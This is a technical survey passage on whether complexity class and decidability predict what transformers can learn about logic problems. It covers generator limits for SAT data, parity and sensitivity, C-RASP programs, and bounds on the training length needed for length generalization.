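Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) raise a more basic objection to generated data in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*. They prove that a polynomial-time program cannot produce every instance of an NP-hard problem with its correct label. The instances it can produce form an easier subproblem. The proof assumes that NP differs from coNP, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. For SAT, this assumption means that no system of quickly checkable proofs has a short proof of unsatisfiability for every unsatisfiable formula.

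The argument for SAT has four steps:

1. Suppose a fast generator outputs formulas with labels that are always correct, making random choices by flipping coins.
2. Record the coin flips that led to one formula labelled "unsatisfiable". Anyone can rerun the generator with the same flips and get the same formula and label.
3. The record is short and quick to check because the generator is fast. It is therefore a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable.
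4. If the generator could produce every unsatisfiable formula, all of them would have short proofs, which contradicts the assumption.

The generator's coin flips also certify the satisfiable formulas it produces. Distinguishing its satisfiable formulas from its unsatisfiable ones is therefore a problem in both NP and coNP, and no such problem is NP-hard if NP ≠ coNP.

A program can generate any satisfiable SAT formula by picking an assignment and adding random clauses that the assignment satisfies. It could generate unsatisfiable formulas by starting from a known contradiction and disguising it, but there will always be some that it cannot produce.

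The problems that a generator misses can matter a great deal. Yehuda and colleagues constructed an artificial NP-hard problem in which the first bit reveals the answer for almost any long input that a fast generator produces. They also trained an LSTM on a real NP-complete problem, deciding whether the results of one database query always include those of another. A theorem prover labelled a small set of query pairs, and a program turned each pair into 99 more by rewriting it in ways that preserve the answer. The LSTM scored 94.2% on new pairs made by the same method, but did much worse on larger pairs that the prover had labelled directly. Transformers did about as well as the LSTM.

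The theorem does not cover the Manchester satisfiability studies, because Schlegel and colleagues and Madusanka and colleagues drew sentences without knowing whether they were satisfiable and then ran a theorem prover, which can take exponential time in the worst case. This is practical for small problems. A formula with 12 variables has only 4,096 assignments, and even the 15-variable formulas of Pan and colleagues have 32,768. Vampire finished on every problem that Schlegel and colleagues generated, so they did not have to discard the hardest ones. The theorem also describes only what happens as problems grow, so it does not limit what a generator can cover at a fixed size.

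Labelling with a solver removes the theoretical obstacle, since random sampling can then in principle produce any contradiction. A practical obstacle remains because sampling rarely produces contradictions that need long proofs, so a model can score well without learning to handle them. A high score therefore means more if the labels come from a solver and the score holds up on contradictions with long proofs. If the labels come from planted solutions or from rewriting, the score may apply only to the subproblem that the generator can reach. Slow labelling also limits the size of the training problems, above all in the EXPTIME and NEXPTIME fragments, so a model would have to generalize from small examples to larger ones. Yehuda and colleagues stress that their theorem concerns the data, not what a network could learn from better data. The theorem does not apply to methods that need no labels,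 such as some forms of reinforcement learning.

### A weak predictor at these sizes

In these experiments, complexity class poorly predicts how hard a fragment is to learn. Negated nouns, a second quantifier and how the problems were sampled all explain the differences in accuracy at least as well. This is not surprising, because each problem has at most a few dozen sentences. In Schlegel and colleagues' random problems, the average proof of a contradiction used fewer than four sentences, so the exponential growth in computation that separates the classes hardly arises.

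If a fragment's complexity class limited learning, the accuracy gap between fragments with easier and harder decision problems should widen as problems grow. In the satisfiability study by Madusanka and colleagues, the gap between syllogisms and pronouns was 18 points at the trained sizes, 11 points with up to 20 nouns and verbs, and 13 points beyond that. All the scores were falling towards 50%, which narrows any gap, so these figures don't rule out an effect. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would match the fragments by sentence length and proof length, train a model on each at several problem sizes, and check whether the harder fragments need increasingly more examples.

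## Does decidability predict what a transformer can learn?

Decidability predicts what a transformer can learn even less well than complexity class does, because it doesn't separate any of the tasks tested so far. Every experiment limits the size of its problems, and a yes-or-no problem with finitely many inputs is always decidable, since an algorithm can look up the answers in a table. This is true even when the full problem is undecidable. For example, no algorithm can tell for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in natural numbers. But only finitely many of these equations have at most 100 symbols, so a table of the right answers for them exists, even if nobody knows all its entries.

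Decidability at every size doesn't make a problem learnable either. A program can decide parity, which is whether a string has an odd number of 1s, using one bit of memory that it flips at each 1. Yet the transformers that Butoi and colleagues trained on parity did little better than chance.

We can better predict what a transformer can learn by considering what its layers can compute and which of those computations training is likely to find. In this theory, decidability matters as a property of the set of candidate solutions, not of the task.

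### What one pass can compute

A transformer processes all positions in parallel, and its number of layers doesn't grow with the input. Complexity theorists describe this kind of computation with circuits. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using "and", "or", "not" and majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier proofs that everything a standard transformer can compute in one pass is in TC0.

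Parity is in TC0. For four bits, a circuit can test in parallel whether there are at least one, two, three or four ones. The number of ones is odd if there is at least one but not at least two, or at least three but not at least four. Longer strings need more gates but no more depth.

Evaluating a formula made of zeros, ones and connectives is probably not in TC0. It is complete for NC1, a class of problems for circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, so it is in TC0 only if the two classes are equal. Reasoning with Horn clauses is complete for the larger class P, so a transformer that answers in one pass can decide it at every size only if TC0 equals P. This is consistent with the networks that Zhang and colleagues built by hand, which need an extra layer for each extra round of forward chaining.

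Claims of this kind need checking against results from the autumn of 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved in October, and in November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that the classes VP and VNP differ. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the VP versus VNP problem as a long-recognised warm-up for P versus NP. The proofs are about circuits that add and multiply numbers, so they don't settle how TC0 relates to NC1 or P. A news search in early December 2026 found no report that anyone had settled whether TC0 equals NC1. The limits on formula evaluation and Horn clauses therefore still rest on an assumption.

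A transformer can in principle simulate any Turing machine if it uses a chain of thought, which adds another pass for every token written. But the proofs only show that suitable parameters exist. Training may not find them, and parity is the best-studied case where it usually fails to.

### Possible but fragile

A function's average sensitivity is the number of single-bit changes that would change its answer, averaged over all strings of n bits. For parity it is n, the highest possible value, because every single-bit change changes the answer. For majority, which is true when more than half of the bits are ones, it is only about 8 when n is 100, because a single bit can change the answer only when the ones and zeros are almost balanced.

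*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) uses average sensitivity to prove that no one-layer transformer computes parity at every input length. In a single layer, each attention head outputs a weighted average to which every bit contributes separately, so the answer depends on a fixed number of weighted sums of the bits, combined by a fixed rule. For inputs of length n, the average sensitivity of such a function grows roughly like √n at most, while parity's grows like n.

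Two layers are enough, but the known two-layer constructions rely on unrealistic assumptions, such as position codes that depend on the total length of the string. Kozachinskiy and colleagues remove these assumptions with a four-layer construction. Butoi and colleagues used five-layer networks, so a lack of layers can't explain why those networks failed.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains the difficulty by how precisely the parameters must be set. Because attention averages over positions, changing one of n bits typically shifts the result by only about 1/n. To change its answer, the network has to magnify that difference. Layer normalization can do this because it divides a vector by its standard deviation, which magnifies the vector a lot when the deviation is tiny. For parity, the magnification has to grow with the length of the string,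 and slight changes to the parameters can undo that magnification.

They measure this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the network's output after a small random change to its parameters. Suppose the correct outputs are 1 and −1, and the network is wide compared with its number of layers. Hahn and Rofin prove that for very long strings, however small the change to the parameters, sharpness is at least about

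S / n,

where S is the average sensitivity. For parity this is 1, which is as bad as replacing every answer with 0, halfway between the two correct outputs. For majority, S/n tends to zero as n grows, so the theorem implies no such fragility.

This helps explain why networks trained on short strings fail on longer ones. Training rarely finds parameters that are exactly right. Parameters that are slightly off can compute parity correctly on short strings, but at some length the small error makes the answers wrong.

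In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority and two other functions less sensitive than parity, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on part of the truth table of random ten-bit functions. The networks filled in the missing entries in a way that made the resulting function less sensitive than the real one. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) cites several earlier experiments that found the same bias toward less sensitive functions.

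A preference for low sensitivity would also favour shortcuts such as counting the rules in a SimpleLogic problem, since adding or removing one rule hardly changes the count. This is only an analogy, because the theorem covers strings of independent bits. The theorem also describes the solutions, not how training reaches them, and it applies to encoders in the limit of very long inputs.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the fragility. If the network writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found that with these steps, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits.

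### A programming language for counting

Sensitivity explains why parity is hard, but it doesn't identify the tasks on which transformers will generalize to longer inputs. In 2024, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that these are the tasks with a short program in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations suit transformers. Later work uses C-RASP, a related language that is more precisely defined and consists mainly of counting operations.

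A C-RASP program works through a string from left to right. At each position it can:

- check which symbol is there;
- count the positions so far at which some condition holds;
- multiply counts by fixed whole numbers, add them up and compare the result with a constant;
- combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

It accepts the string if its final condition is true at the last position.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a program that recognises correctly matched brackets nested at most four deep. In words, it reads:

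1. In range: the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones is between 0 and 4.
2. Always in range: condition 1 has failed at 0 positions so far.
3. Balanced: there are equally many opening and closing brackets.
4. Accept if conditions 2 and 3 are both true.

The table follows the program on the string "())(", which has the right number of each bracket in the wrong order.

| Symbol | Opening so far | Closing so far | In range | Always in range | Balanced |
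|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| ) | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| ) | 1 | 2 | no | no | no |
| ( | 2 | 2 | yes | no | yes |

Condition 2 is false at the last position, so the program rejects the string. Condition 2 counts the failures of a condition that also uses counts, so the program has depth two. A transformer needs about one layer for each level of counting.

C-RASP programs can't recognise parity because, on strings of a single repeated symbol, their output stops changing once the string is long enough. The idealised transformers of Sälzer and colleagues can't recognise it for much the same reason.

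In 2025, Xinting Huang and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. For each length n, the learner picks a transformer that is right on every string up to that length. It prefers simple transformers in which the effect of position depends only on relative distance and vanishes at large distances. As n grows, the learner is guaranteed to reach a method that also works on longer strings if and only if C-RASP can express the task.

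In experiments, C-RASP has also predicted fairly well which tasks ordinarily trained transformers can do on inputs longer than those in training. Its predictions for logic are pessimistic because everything C-RASP can express lies inside TC0. Unless TC0 equals P, no C-RASP program decides Horn-clause problems of every size, let alone SAT.

The guarantee is limited because Huang and colleagues' learner doesn't use gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, and their theorem doesn't specify how large n must be.

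### How long must the training strings be?

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) addresses the missing value of n. Suppose a learner knows that the right program has size at most c. The length complexity for size c is the smallest N such that any two programs of size at most c that behave differently do so on some string of length at most N. Correct labels for all strings up to length N are therefore enough to identify the right program's behaviour. If the learner has labels only for shorter strings, it may have to guess between two behaviours that both fit.

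For instance, a program that accepts strings with at least 1,000 a's and a program that rejects everything both reject every string shorter than 1,000 symbols. No training set of these shorter strings can distinguish the two programs.

Chen and colleagues study a learner that tries programs from simplest to most complex and stops at the first one that fits the data. They prove that no other learner can succeed with shorter strings. The table gives sufficient string lengths for several kinds of hypothesis. The last row covers only a restricted kind of two-layer C-RASP program, with K conditions in the first layer.

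| Hypotheses | Measure of size | Sufficient length |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | c states | 2c − 2 |
| Context-free grammars | Description length c | No computable bound |
| One-layer C-RASP | Largest constant T | Proportional to T² |
| Restricted two-layer C-RASP | T and K | T raised to a power proportional to K |

The seven strings of at most two bits, counting the empty string, are enough to identify parity uniquely among two-state automata. Parity is therefore trivial for a learner that chooses among small automata, but it is very hard for a transformer to learn, even though the task is equally decidable in both cases.

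Decidability determines whether anyone can calculate a sufficient length. Chen and colleagues prove that a computable bound on that length exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two hypotheses are equivalent, meaning that they give the same answer on every string.

In one direction, a bound gives an equivalence test. For two programs of size at most c, the test calculates the bound N for that size and runs both programs on every string up to length N. If their outputs always match, the programs are equivalent.

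Conversely, given an equivalence test, we can compute the length complexity for programs of size at most c. We list the finitely many pairs of such programs and use the test to discard the equivalent pairs. For each remaining pair, we try longer and longer strings until the two programs disagree. The length complexity is the length of the longest string needed for any pair.

A task can be decidable even when no computable bound on the training length exists. Context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as those of programming languages, are an example. For any one grammar, an algorithm can decide, in time proportional to the cube of a string's length, whether the string fits the grammar. But no algorithm can decide whether two grammars produce the same strings, so the training length has no computable bound for these grammars in general.

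### How counting encodes multiplication

Chen and colleagues left open whether C-RASP programs in general have a computable bound. Yang and colleagues proved that they don't, even with only two layers.

The proof starts from polynomial equations in natural numbers. Adding variables turns any such equation into a list of simple ones of the form x = c, x + y = z or x × y = z. A string can represent the variables' values by how often each letter occurs. Checking x = c or x + y = z then only requires comparing counts, but checking x × y = z requires a special arrangement of the letters.

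To represent 2 × 3 = 6, write two x's, followed by three copies of the block "zzyZZY":

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

The string has two x's, three y's and six z's. The program uses the capital letters to check that every block has the right size. At each y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's. At each Y, the number of z's must equal the number of Z's.

| Checkpoint | z so far | Z so far | Difference | Required |
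|---|---|---|---|---|
| First y | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| First Y | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second y | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second Y | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Third y | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Third Y | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

C-RASP can't reset a count to zero, but the helpers bring the difference back to zero after each block. Further conditions keep the letters in the right order. Every check is linear, yet the strings that pass all of them are exactly those in which z occurs x · y times.

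To encode the whole list, the program joins such strings with a marker between them and checks that each variable has the same value wherever it is used. It accepts some string exactly when the original equation has a solution. An algorithm that could tell whether a C-RASP program accepts any string would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is impossible. Testing whether a program accepts nothing is the same as testing whether it is equivalent to one that always rejects, so equivalence is undecidable too. The theorem of Chen and colleagues then implies that no computable bound exists.

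Presburger arithmetic is decidable because it has no multiplication. One-layer C-RASP programs only compare counts of symbols, and they likewise have a computable bound. A second layer lets a program check these comparisons throughout the string, which is enough to express multiplication.

The restricted two-layer bound in the table above doesn't contradict this result. The restricted programs can't use constants in comparisons such as "opening brackets minus closing brackets is at most 4", so they can't express the bracket program.

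### What this means for a single task

Each of these C-RASP programs is easy to run on a given string, so the task it defines is decidable. But no algorithm can calculate, for every size limit c, a training length that is sufficient for all programs within that limit.

A sufficient length still exists for every task that C-RASP can express. There are only finitely many programs up to a given size, so some finite length is enough to distinguish any two that differ. For simple tasks, that length may be short and easy to calculate. For example, Majority has a one-layer program with small constants, so the one-layer bound applies to it.

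The theorem rules out a general method for certifying that the training strings are long enough, but a learner may still find the right program for a particular problem from much shorter strings, without any proof that it has done so.

Yang and colleagues suggest that their result is one reason length generalization fails in practice. It seems unlikely to explain most observed failures. The proof depends on programs that encode arbitrary equations, but experiments usually involve simple rules, and performance often drops at about twice the training length. Fragile solutions and unfamiliar positions are more likely causes of these failures.

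### Bounds for transformers that round

The transformers in this theorem round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, but real computers round inside attention too. Yang and colleagues show that transformers with fixed precision throughout correspond to a weaker form of C-RASP without negative coefficients. Its programs can count up to a fixed threshold, as in "at least 1,000 a's", but they can't compare two unlimited counts, as in "more a's than b's".

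For these transformers, the length complexity is at most exponential in their size, and it is exponential in the worst case. For example, a condition that requires exactly n a's can store n in binary. Twenty binary digits can encode a number around a million, so a short program may need a training string of about a million symbols. The bound is computable, but obtaining it requires a less capable model.

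Even this bound seemed to require an impossible amount of data, because the number of strings up to an exponential length is doubly exponential. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the amount to a single exponential by writing repeated parts of strings in short form, so that a million a's followed by one b takes only a few symbols. If two of these programs differ, they differ on some string whose short form is at most polynomially long. A training set needs only the strings with short forms up to that length, and there are only exponentially many of them.

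The new bound may explain why transformers often fail to extend a bounded version of parity to longer strings, even though C-RASP can express it. The task is to accept strings with an even number of a's, but at most 2k of them. A C-RASP program can do this for any k by listing the allowed numbers 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 2k. The program's size therefore grows with k, and the bound on the number of training examples is exponential in k. For the task "more than k a's", the program only has to store k in binary, and the bound is polynomial in k.

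On strings two to three times as long as those in training, accuracy on the limited parity task fell from nearly perfect for k = 2 to 84.2% for k = 8 and 74.2% for k = 64. On "more than k a's", it was at least 93.8% for every k tested. This fits the prediction, but an upper bound can't prove that the harder task needs more data.

The long strings are also a poor test of parity. Most strings with an odd number of a's have far more than 2k a's, so a model can reject them by checking only the limit. If the odd numbers are evenly spread, such a model would score about 97% for k = 8. The difficulty on shorter strings is better evidence. From k = 16 upwards, the networks no longer reached 100% even at the lengths used in training.

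### Few long strings or many short ones

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies the trade-off between the number of training examples and their length for fixed-precision transformers. Such a transformer behaves like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. The paper compares the trained transformer with the correct one by combining them into a single automaton of this kind, whose longest path has at most C steps. If the two transformers agree on all strings up to length C, they agree on all strings.

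A random string may be too short to get through all those steps. With s symbols in the alphabet, each new symbol moves the automaton forward with probability at least 1/s until it reaches a final state. For N random training strings of length up to K, the error on longer strings is, with high probability, at most proportional to

1 / (N × a),

where a is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with probability 1/s.

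With two symbols and C = 20, a is 1/2^20, or about one in a million, for strings of length 20, and about 0.56 for strings of length 40. Doubling the length therefore improves the bound as much as using more than half a million times as many strings. Beyond length 40, extra length gains little because a can't exceed 1.

Henry and colleagues tested the idea with ordinary training on three kinds of task, including recognising whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared. With longer training strings, models often needed far fewer examples to do well on strings five times as long. The constants in the formulas are too large to give realistic numbers for a particular model.

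Pan and colleagues trained each model on half a million traces. The theory doesn't cover SAT, but it suggests testing whether a model trained on fewer traces of larger formulas, with the same total number of tokens, might learn a method that generalizes further.

### Which chains of thought extend to longer problems?

A chain of thought can express any computation, but the guarantee of length generalization covers much less. Kraus and colleagues consider chains that a C-RASP program with some information about position can produce token by token, from a fixed set of tokens. They prove that every yes-or-no problem solved by such a chain is in TC0. For problems outside TC0, the idealized learner will fail at some longer test length, no matter how long its training examples are.

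For example, a transformer that writes out the steps of forward chaining may do well on problems of the sizes it was trained on. But Horn-clause reasoning is P-complete, so no chain of thought with a fixed number of tokens can be guaranteed to work for all sizes unless TC0 equals P.

Kraus and colleagues attribute the difficulty to two operations, copying an arbitrary string, in which the same pattern may occur several times, and finding the latest value of something that has changed repeatedly. Solver traces use both. For instance, Pan and colleagues' traces copy the surviving assignments after each backtrack. These operations may contribute to the models' failure on larger formulas, although nobody has tested that directly.

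Kraus and colleagues propose a remedy for each problem. To make copying easier, they give every position in the input its own label, called a signpost token. To avoid searching for the latest value, they record each change along with the old value. Suppose a variable starts at 0 and the trace contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. The model can tell by counting that the current value is 1, without locating the last change. They prove that, with both remedies and an unlimited supply of labels, the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine on longer inputs. The length of the trace grows in proportion to the machine's running time.

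Parity doesn't need labels, but the format of the chain still matters. For the string 1101, the chain that works is "even, odd, even, odd". The model alternates between the two words until it has written one more word than the input has ones, and the last word is the answer. At each step, the model only has to compare these two counts and look at the previous word.

They trained models with 25 million parameters on inputs of up to 30 symbols. With the counting format, the models could compute parity on inputs twice as long, while a standard chain of thought failed. So the low sharpness that Hahn and Rofin measured with written steps makes parity easier to learn at a given length but doesn't ensure that the method will work on longer strings. Signposts improved formula evaluation on longer inputs, and combining the two remedies worked best for tracking the order of five objects. These results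 come from the three best training runs in each case, chosen partly for their accuracy on longer inputs, so a typical run would probably do worse.

Real models have a fixed set of tokens, so they can't have unlimited labels. Their context window is also fixed, and Kraus and colleagues point out that about half as many labels as the window has positions would be enough. A model trained this way could learn a method that works for every input that fits in its window, but that method would still be bounded.
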